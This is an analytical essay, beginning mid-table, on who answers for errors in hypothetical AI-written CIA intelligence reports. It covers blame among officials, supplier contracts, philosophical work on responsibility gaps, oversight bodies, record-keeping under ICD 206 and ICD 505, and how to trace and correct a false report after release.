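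| Pentagon official who moved the ship | That nobody had read the sources, and that "very unlikely" can mean nearly one in five | Public criticism, dismissal |

The biggest share belongs to the official who commissioned the system, if that official also approved it for reports to readers outside the agency. They couldn't have foreseen this particular omission, but an omission rate of 12% means that the chance of at least one in the first 20 reports is

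1 − 0.88²⁰ = 0.92.

The approval process under ICD 505 should have dealt with this, because a reviewer with 20 minutes to read the draft would not have noticed a document it left out. But the person who gave the approval may be hard to find. Ratcliffe said in June that the CIA had made nearly 400 technology acquisitions in six months by cutting red tape and delegating authority "to the lowest possible level". The officer who signed the contract may have thought they were buying a drafting aid, and someone else may have started sending its drafts to the White House.

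The releasing officer had the list of documents and could have stopped the report. But if the officer had 20 minutes and instructions to check the wording, the instructions were mostly at fault. The officer deserves more blame if they noticed that the report relied on one launch site and let it pass.

ICD 505 makes the chief AI officer responsible for overseeing the system throughout its life and for dealing with performance "outside of expected performance". A 12% omission rate that everyone knew about is technically expected performance, so the officer could claim that nothing had gone wrong, but that is a poor excuse for someone who could have objected to the rate. The officer also sets up the process for finding out who is accountable and might have to investigate their own decision, so someone else at the agency should run that inquiry.

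The director answers for the outcome regardless of what he knew. How much he is to blame depends on whether he approved the policy of light review or failed to ask about it. The Pentagon official had a fair warning and a telephone number to call, and was about to do something that could get people killed. Officials normally have to rely on intelligence they can't check, but the notice made clear that nobody else had checked this report either.

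Different facts would move most of the responsibility elsewhere:

- If the releasing officer had two hours and orders to go through the retrieved documents, they are the main person at fault.
- If a manager had instructed the system to play down missile threats, the manager is.
- If the supplier changed the model in February without telling the CIA, and the old version would have included the cable, much of the responsibility moves to the supplier.
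- If nobody read the report before release, whoever approved automatic release has to answer for it as if they had signed it.

The CIA can punish its staff severely, but nothing obliges it to impose the sanctions in the table. The National Security Act lets the director dismiss any CIA officer when he considers it advisable in the national interest, and since *Webster v. Doe* (1988) courts have reviewed such dismissals only on narrow grounds, mainly constitutional ones. In 2005 the CIA's inspector general recommended that the agency consider disciplining officials over failures before the 11 September attacks. The director, Porter Goss, declined, arguing that singling people out would discourage junior officers from taking risks.

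### What the supplier owes

Under the US government's standard terms for commercial products, a seller warrants that the product is fit for the purpose described in the contract. The same terms exclude liability for consequential damage, meaning losses that result from using a defective product the buyer has accepted. The seller might have to repair the model or refund some money, but it wouldn't pay for the consequences of moving the ship. The CIA has its own procurement powers and may have negotiated different terms that are not public.

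The contract's description of the tool's purpose is therefore important. If it describes a tool that helps analysts draft, the CIA can hardly complain that the tool was unfit to write assessments by itself. The fishermen's families would have little hope of compensation from the CIA or the contractor in an American court, because US law protects most discretionary government decisions from lawsuits, and contractors can share some of that protection when they build to the government's design.

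Ellis warned that the CIA could not depend on the "whims of a single company" and said that suppliers would not "dictate how and when" the agency lawfully uses their products, according to Politico. He named no company, but his remarks came amid a dispute in which the AI developer Anthropic had refused to lift restrictions on using its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by designating Anthropic's products a supply chain risk, and the company challenged the designation in court.

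Those restrictions concerned purposes the company objected to. A supplier may also restrict a use because the model isn't reliable enough for it, for example by ruling out forecasts that no person has checked against the file. Ellis's published remarks don't separate these two kinds of restriction, and "how and when" is broad enough to cover both. The CIA has good reason not to let a company decide which lawful missions it can carry out, since nobody elected the company. But if the agency insists on being free to ignore a warning about reliability, it should also take responsibility when the warning proves right.

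Suppliers could abuse that principle by warning that any output may be wrong. Such a warning tells the buyer nothing useful and shouldn't free the supplier from responsibility. A warning ought to count only if it is specific enough to act on, such as "in our tests the model left out contrary evidence in about one report in eight".

Ellis plans to use several suppliers and, according to Legaltech Monitor, warned against thinking that one company has a significant advantage over the others. If he is right, the CIA can credibly threaten to replace a bad supplier, which is probably a stronger sanction than any warranty. But using several suppliers can also make it harder to assign blame. One company's model may search the files, a second company's may write the report, and a third's may check it. Each company can then blame the other two for a cable missing from the report. Only a log of what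 each model received and wrote would show which model was at fault, so every contract should require one.

The contracts should also require suppliers to give notice before they change a model. Under ICD 505, an agency must warn the intelligence community's chief AI officer at least 30 days before an expected change to its AI that could seriously disrupt another agency's work. It can't do that if the supplier updates the model without warning. A frozen copy of each version the CIA has used would also help, because investigators could run it again on the March file.

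### Whether anyone is really to blame

Answering for an error is different from being to blame for it. A person answers for an error by explaining and correcting it, a job an agency can give to anyone, but is to blame only if they were at fault. The Cipher Brief's *Human Agency in a Technology Mediated World*, an essay by a former CIA official on a speech by the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, rules out the model for both, on the grounds that AI "cannot assume responsibility for consequences". The CIA can withdraw a bad model, but that fixes a problem rather than holding the model responsible. It doesn't follow that some person must be to blame instead, and philosophers have argued about that for two decades.

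Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody is responsible for some of the harm caused by machines that learn. He reasoned that we can fairly hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could know how it would behave and could control it. The manufacturer or operator of an ordinary machine can do both. But a machine that learns behaves in ways that depend on its training and experience, and nobody can predict or control that behavior in detail. He concluded that society has to either accept this gap in responsibility or give up such machines.

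The argument is weakest in its first step, which demands too much control. Nobody controlled which document the system would leave out of the March report, but an employer doesn't control every sentence an employee writes either, and is still to blame for giving important work to someone known to leave things out. Johannes Himmelreich makes the related argument in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) that a commander who orders the use of an autonomous weapon can be responsible for what it does. There is no responsibility gap in the missile case, because the commissioning official had the trial result.

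A responsibility gap could arise in a different case. Suppose the trial had covered 2,000 reports without a single omission, the reviewers were competent and had enough time, and the model then failed in a way nobody had seen before. It would be unfair to blame anyone. Such gaps also occur without AI, since an adversary can fool a careful human analyst without anyone being at fault. But an agency could make them more common by not testing its systems, because officials who know less seem to have less to answer for. The obvious remedy is to treat a failure to test as a fault in itself.

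John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that a responsibility gap can be welcome, because leaving some terrible choices to a machine spares people the burden of making them. That may hold for deciding which patient gets the last hospital bed, but it has little bearing on the missile report, because whether a test is coming is a question of fact. People have more reason to get facts right if they expect to answer for errors.

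In a government agency, the more common difficulty is that so many people contribute to a decision that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is responsible for the result. Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. For example, the CIA's inspector general found that 50 to 60 people had read, in early 2000, at least one of the cables about the travel of Khalid al-Mihdhar and another future hijacker, but none of them got the men onto a watchlist.

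Thompson preferred to judge each person by what they contributed and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected putting all the responsibility on the person at the top, who may have known nothing, or on the organisation as a whole, which lets every individual off. In his account, ignorance is a weak excuse if an official should have expected that kind of mistake, even without foreseeing the particular one. This is the standard that counts most heavily against the commissioning official.

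It also helps to answer the excuse that someone else was supposed to catch the error. Suppose that three people each check a report and that each catches 60% of serious omissions. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss one is

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6%.

If each relaxes because the other two are there, and catches only 30%, the chance is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34%.

Three relaxed checkers are then hardly better than one careful checker, who would miss 40% of errors. Each can blame the other two, but each is also part of the reason the other two relaxed.

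In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), Philip Pettit objects to holding only individuals responsible. An organisation can reach a bad result through many small faults, none of which deserves much blame, so adding up those faults leaves some of the responsibility unassigned. He argues that an organisation that can weigh reasons and act on them can itself be responsible. This seems true of the CIA, which could apologise for the March report and change its procedures. But an agency can't feel shame or be fired, so blaming only "the CIA" would change very little for the people who decide how carefully to check the next report.

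In practice, the blame may fall on the person most directly involved. Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a moral crumple zone in a 2019 article, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame, which protects the technology and the people who built it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

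The releasing officer with 20 minutes fits this description almost perfectly. The idea also has experimental support. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) gave people stories about fatal crashes of cars that a human and a machine controlled together, and when both had made a mistake, people blamed the human more. The coverage of the Chinese ship contains a small example too. CNN attributed the misidentified cargo to the chatbot, but a newspaper summary attributed it to the analyst.

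Elish describes a danger, but that doesn't mean every operator is innocent. The analyst in the ship case chose the question and circulated the answer, and it would be odd to excuse the analyst because a chatbot was involved. Official inquiries sometimes look beyond the operator. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island criticised the operators' actions but also blamed their training, their instructions and the control room's design.

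People can also use the computer as a scapegoat, as Helen Nissenbaum warned in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). A headline about an "AI error" is convenient for everyone who decided how the military would use that AI. A fair test of a person's responsibility is whether they had the information, time and authority to prevent the error. If they lacked one of these, the next question is who withheld it.

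Tracing an error usually leads to whoever designed the work. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, an essay in the CIA's journal, the senior naval intelligence analyst Edmondson argues that digital platforms that reward speed and easily readable output can gradually make deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain. He calls these pressures "structural rather than intentional". This is a good reason not to punish an analyst who worked at the speed the platform encouraged in everyone. It is a weaker excuse for managers, because even unintended pressures come from choices about deadlines and software, which managers can change once they know about the effect.

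### What an agency can delegate

Martin's September 2026 essay in the CIA's journal suggests another way to assign responsibility. It describes intelligence as a delegation in which decision-makers hand over the work of gathering and interpreting information to an intelligence service because they lack the capacity to do it themselves.

This explains why a policymaker who relies on a report is usually not at fault when it is wrong. Policymakers have to delegate, and they delegate to people whose job is to be careful. When the CIA passes the sense-making on to a model, it delegates a second time, with a weaker excuse, because its analysts are able to read a January cable themselves. Saving time and covering more subjects are good reasons to use a model, but an agency that chooses convenience should expect to answer for its risks. The excuse is somewhat stronger if the agency receives far more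 material than its staff could ever read.

Similarly, in American private law, an agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the client for what the subagent does. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of that law, treats a computer program as an instrument of its user rather than an agent, even when it malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected. These rules don't govern what the CIA owes the White House, but the same reasoning applies. The policymaker dealt with the CIA and didn't choose the model, so the CIA should answer to the policymaker first and settle with its supplier afterwards.

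The simplest way to assign responsibility inside the agency is to name one officer for each report before it goes out and put the officer's post and telephone number in the notice. The officer would have access to the file and the power to stop the report, and would answer for it as the analyst's manager would have. If the CIA allows reports to go out automatically, the named officer would be whoever approved that arrangement.

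The named officer may end up taking the blame for errors they had little chance to catch. That risk depends largely on how many reports the officer has to sign. At four reports in an eight-hour day, the officer has two hours for each, and a signature can mean that someone has checked whether the report left out a relevant cable. At 60 a day, the officer has only eight minutes for each, too little for that check, so whoever set the number should sign instead.

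## Finding and correcting an error after release

A named officer can answer for a wrong report only if someone notices the error. Several bodies might notice it, but most see only a small share of reports or wait for a complaint. None has the authority to withdraw a CIA report, so a correction depends on the agency's director or someone acting for the director.

### Who can look into a report

| Body | What starts its work | What it can do |
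|---|---|---|
| CIA product evaluation | A routine programme | Grade reports and send ODNI a yearly status report |
| ODNI product evaluation | A yearly choice of regions or subjects | Grade reports and send findings to agencies and Congress |
| ODNI analytic ombuds | An analyst's concern | Counsel, arbitrate, recommend, open an inquiry |
| CIA inspector general | A complaint or the inspector general's own decision | Investigate with access to staff and files; recommend changes or discipline |
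| President's Intelligence Advisory Board | The president's request or the board's own review | Advise the president |
| House and Senate intelligence committees | A decision by the members | Hold hearings, issue subpoenas, change laws and budgets |

The routine evaluations don't depend on a complaint or scandal, but they are a poor way to catch factual errors because evaluators grade tradecraft. A well-argued report with a false sentence will probably score well unless an evaluator opens the cited document. A report on a country outside the subjects ODNI chose for the year may never be evaluated.

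A CIA analyst who thinks a report breaks the standards must normally use the agency's own complaint procedure first. Under ICD 203, the analyst can go to ODNI's ombuds after exhausting that procedure, or sooner if they believe it won't preserve confidentiality. The ombuds keeps these conversations confidential, except in cases such as significant misconduct or a breach of the law.

The inspector general is better placed to investigate an AI error, because anyone can complain to the office and it can demand logs and contracts. The director can block an investigation to protect vital national security interests, but must explain why to the two intelligence committees. The law also requires agencies to tell those committees about significant intelligence failures, but leaves the CIA to decide which of its failures are significant. The Jerusalem Post reports that House Democrats are preparing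 investigations into the administration's handling of the spy agencies.

### Cuts at ODNI

ODNI's evaluation programme and its ombuds both report to the deputy director for mission integration, so trouble in that office can weaken both.

In August 2025, ODNI (2025) announced a reorganisation called ODNI 2.0, which would shrink the office by more than 40% within weeks. In its fact sheet, ODNI criticised the group that wrote *Global Trends*, a long-range forecast. It said that staff of Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI, had found that a draft violated tradecraft standards to push an agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities". Pushing an agenda would break ICD 203, but the directive also requires analysis to be independent of the president's priorities, so disagreeing with them would not be a violation.

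Bill Pulte, the acting DNI from June 2026, made further cuts to ODNI staff. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Will Ruger, the deputy for mission integration, was on administrative leave, while Curlee and Feinberg (2026), in *Gradually, and Then Suddenly*, write that Pulte fired the head of that office. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*, reported that Pulte announced a fifth round of cuts on 28 July. After an early round removed 51 people, a source defended the cuts to CBS News as careful (*ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*).

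Jay Clayton, who replaced Pulte in August, has reversed some of this. *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that Clayton wants to return the office to its traditional functions. *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (Political Wire, 2026) relays NBC's report that he is asking some dismissed staff to come back.

No public account covers what happened to the people who grade products or to the ombuds, so the effect on finding errors is uncertain. Both offices lost their superior, and ODNI 2.0 gave Mission Integration extra work from other centres, according to MeriTalk's *Acting DNI Pulte Says ODNI Completes 4th Round of Layoffs*. Curlee's objection to the ombuds's reporting line is a fair criticism of the design, but ODNI adopted that line before Trump returned to office.

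### The 19 reports of February 2026

The best-documented recent correction at the CIA began outside the agency and ODNI, with the President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of presidential appointees. The board reviewed hundreds of finished CIA reports from the previous decade and picked out 19. An internal review led by Ellis agreed with the board, and on 20 February 2026 Ratcliffe ordered the agency to retract or substantively revise all of them. Nagaland Post's *CIA retracts 19 intel reports over bias concerns* repeats the Washington Post's count of 17 retractions and two recalls for revision.

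The CIA's grounds were that the reports fell short of tradecraft standards and were not independent of political considerations. It released redacted versions of three reports, which covered pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa (2015), shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic (2020), and women's role in white violent extremism (2021). The 2020 report dates from Trump's first term, so the board did not pick only the work of Democratic administrations.

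The announcement does not identify which tradecraft standard each report failed. A senior official was more specific, according to the IANS article *CIA Retracts 19 Intel Reports for Bias, Failing "Analytic Standards"*. The official called one 2021 assessment an example of how analysts "should not be spending their time" and objected that two reports relied on advocacy groups such as Planned Parenthood. The first complaint is about the choice of subject, which is more a management matter than a flaw in the analysis. ICD 206 allows public sources of any kind, so the second could be a tradecraft fault only if the reports hid the groups' possible bias or relied on them too heavily.

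Senator Tom Cotton, who supported the decision, said he had been sending such reports back for years because they "contain no intelligence", according to *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards* (Lyngaas, 2026). Senator Mark Warner replied in *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) that the board's role is advisory and that intelligence professionals must make these judgments.

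Stabile (2026), in *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, defends the extremism report in detail. The report warned that women were taking on new roles in propaganda and recruitment, and in 2025 an American woman, Dallas Humber, received a 30-year sentence for crimes that included soliciting murder on behalf of a white supremacist network. One later case that fits a report doesn't prove that its tradecraft was sound. But Stabile also points out that the report followed extremist groups that Trump's own 2018 counterterrorism strategy had named, which makes political bias harder to argue. The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* raises the concern that other analysts may learn which conclusions are acceptable.

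The CIA publicly retracted or revised the reports, but its announcement named no author or manager, and Ratcliffe noted that the agency had produced them before his tenure. Particle.news' *CIA Retracts or Revises 19 Intelligence Reports After Standards Review* says the agency declined to describe any discipline and said some authors might have left. Such departures are one drawback of correcting a report after five or ten years. A separate dispute, over the assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election, had much more personal consequences. Lawfare describes a criminal referral and an FBI interview for John Brennan, a former CIA director.

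Ellis led the internal review of the 19 reports and also announced the first AI-written report. If that report turned out to be wrong, someone else should lead the review of it, because Ellis would be judging a project he had promoted.

The case is a precedent for withdrawing reports but a weak one for correcting facts, since the CIA's announcement doesn't identify a false statement in any of them. Nagaland Post reports that the CIA would delete the retracted reports from its databases. Removing a bad report from the files an AI system searches is essential, because the system may otherwise cite it again. But ICD 206 requires agencies to keep each report on the central list, with its sources, as a document of record. Without an archived copy, nobody could check later whether the retraction was justified.

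### When there is no author to ask

A model's explanation of why it wrote a sentence may be unrelated to how it produced the sentence, so an investigator has to rely on records and on rerunning the system.

ODNI's ICD 505 provides another route for complaints when a report has no analyst who could go to the ombuds. It requires agencies to have procedures for reporting misuse of AI, accept anonymous complaints when appropriate, and tell users how to give feedback on an AI's performance. An analyst who works with the system is clearly a user, but a White House official who only reads its reports may not be, even though that official is the most likely to notice when a report contradicts what a foreign minister said in person.

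An analyst who misreads a cable usually introduces the error into one or two reports, although other reports may then repeat it. A model that misreads the same cable can put the error into every report on that subject in a week. If the agency files those reports in the archive that the system searches, the system can later retrieve its own mistake and use it as evidence. However, a repeated error is easier to trace when software caused it. Investigators can search thousands of reports for references to the same document, and engineers can reproduce the mistake and test a repair, which they cannot do with an error made by a tired analyst.

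Investigators can do this only if the system that wrote the report is still available. If an inquiry into a March report opens in the autumn, the agency may have changed models twice by then.

### The records an inquiry needs

To reconstruct how an AI-written report was produced, investigators need the finished text, the documents the system retrieved, its instructions and settings, the drafts, the model version and the approvals. ICD 206 and ICD 505 cover some of these records better than others.

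| Record | ICD 206 | ICD 505 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished report with endnotes | Keep as a document of record | No specific rule |
| Cited documents | Keep for at least a year if regular storage doesn't cover them | Keep traceable to the output as far as practicable |
| Documents retrieved but not cited | No rule | Keep traceable as far as practicable |
| Instructions, settings and drafts | No rule | Arguably the same traceability duty |
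| Model version | No rule | Entry in a central registry |
| Approvals | No rule | A process for approving the system, not each report |

ODNI's ICD 206 sets a one-year minimum for keeping cited sources that may change or disappear, such as web pages, phone calls and "a chat session transcript". The last example also fits a conversation with a chatbot, though the drafters in 2015 were presumably thinking of chats between people. This clause would require an analyst who cites a chatbot conversation to keep the transcript, but not an analyst who uses the chatbot's answer without citing it.

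The next sentence of the directive covers reports whose judgments are valid for a set period. It requires the agency to keep that source information for that period or five years, "whichever is shorter". The drafters' example was a national estimate, which may look years ahead, so they probably meant to lengthen the minimum. But a missile forecast dated 16 March that runs to 1 June is valid for only 11 weeks. Read literally, the rule would let the CIA discard the saved pages on the day the forecast can first be scored. The more sensible reading keeps one year as the minimum.

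Even a year is a short time to keep records for later review, since the three reports that the CIA released in February were between four and eleven years old. If an agency had kept material for only the minimum period, a review that looked back a decade would find none of it. Other federal records rules may require longer retention, and ICD 206 doesn't override them.

ICD 505 sets no retention periods. It requires the intelligence community's AI models to be registered, but only after the community's chief AI officer has designated a registry, and that officer decides what an entry contains. An entry with a name, version and date would show investigators which model wrote the report but wouldn't let them run that model again. Agencies must also audit their AI "periodically", but the directive states no interval and requires only that the agency's own personnel be able to verify the results.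 It doesn't require the CIA to send an audit to ODNI or Congress.

The safest rule would be to keep the full log for as long as the report. Security officers could object that such a log gathers the most sensitive cables in one place, where a single leak would expose them all. The agency can reduce that risk by storing document identifiers instead of copies, provided the originals stay in the archive. It can also restrict access to the log as tightly as access to the most sensitive document listed in it.

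### Three weeks after release

Suppose that on 16 March the CIA sends out an AI-written assessment that a missile test before 1 June is unlikely. One sentence states that a fire in January destroyed the ministry's only truck-mounted launcher. The cited cable reports a fire at the depot, but two paragraphs later it adds that the launcher had left the day before. On 6 April an analyst writing about the depot spots the mistake and calls the number in the notice.

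The officer named in the notice should first preserve the evidence by stopping any automatic deletion of logs and saving the model version, which a routine update could replace that night. The officer then reads the cable and asks the issuing office whether it has since issued a correction. This should take an hour or two.

Readers come next, on the same day. The Pentagon official who may have sent the warning ship home gets a phone call, because that decision is still reversible and there are eight weeks left in which a test could happen. Everyone else who received the report gets a written correction, which could look like this:

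> Our 16 March assessment stated that a fire destroyed the ministry's only truck-mounted launcher. This is false, because the launcher had left the depot before the fire. We now judge the chance of a missile test before 1 June to be roughly even, up from unlikely. An AI wrote the assessment, and nobody had checked the citation for this claim. Please stop using the assessment and send this correction to anyone you gave its judgment to.

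The correction has to state the new judgment, because a reader who learns only that a sentence about a fire was wrong, for example, may not see why the error matters.

The officer also tells the CIA's chief AI officer, whose processes under ICD 505 must cover inaccurate outputs. If the CIA suspends the system and another agency's work depends on it, the CIA must notify the intelligence community's chief AI officer as soon as practicable. The inspector general should hear about the error if someone ignored an earlier warning or tried to hide the mistake. The intelligence committees should hear about it if anyone took significant action based on the report, or if the fault is widespread.

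Then the CIA looks for other affected reports, starting with the searches that software can do fully.

1. Find every report that cites the cable. Its identifier makes this a matter of minutes.
2. Use the logs to find reports for which the system retrieved the cable without citing it, since the false claim may have shaped their conclusions.
3. Find every report, whoever wrote it, that cites the 16 March assessment or repeats the claim about the launcher.
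4. Look for the same kind of mistake with other documents. A keyword search can't do this, so people have to read a sample.

The last search is by far the hardest. Suppose this model version has written 420 reports, and reviewers check a random 60 of them without finding another case. If 19 of the 420 had the same fault, a sample of 60 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. The reviewers can be fairly confident that fewer than 20 reports have the fault, but not that none do. They should therefore read every report that could lead to military action, and accept more risk with the rest.

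The 16 March assessment needs a recall because its main judgment depended on the false sentence. A survey of the country's fire services that mentions the launcher in passing needs only a revised sentence and a note of the change. ODNI's 2020 rules on revised and recalled products probably apply in both cases. The CIA should remove every faulty version from the files that its AI systems search. It should keep a copy in the archive, marked as recalled or revised, along with the logs, the saved model and the correction.

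Engineers can then run the saved system again on the March file. If it makes the same mistake in 7 of 20 runs, they have a fault they can work on. If a repaired version gets all 20 right, that is encouraging but not conclusive, because a system that failed 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing the test.

### "Course correct as we go"

In his June speech on technology, Ratcliffe promised that the CIA would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go". In the version he delivered, quoted by Insurance Journal (2026), the correction explicitly comes after the experiment. This is a sensible policy for buying software, because the CIA can try a tool for six months and drop it if it doesn't work. Ratcliffe was speaking mainly about adopting technology, so it would be unfair to treat the line as a complete policy on wrong reports.

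Correcting as you go works when errors show up quickly and someone can still undo their effects, but it is poorly suited to reports. The launcher error surfaced after three weeks only because an analyst happened to read the same cable. If a test had taken place in the second week, the correction would have come too late for the fishing boats. Most errors won't get a last-minute recheck like the one that stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship.

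Ratcliffe made a more relevant commitment in February, when he said of the 19 reports that the CIA has "a responsibility to correct the record" when it finds compromised analysis. Those retractions show that the agency can withdraw finished reports and announce it publicly. They are much weaker evidence that it can find errors promptly, since an outside board found the problems years later. There is no public evidence on whether the CIA keeps the logs and old models it would need to trace an AI's error through hundreds of reports.

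His promise would be easier to judge if the CIA told the intelligence committees each year how many AI-written reports it had corrected and how many days passed between each report's release and the first warning to a reader. A low number of corrections could mean that the system makes few mistakes or that few people look for them, so the agency would also have to disclose how many released reports someone had checked against their sources.
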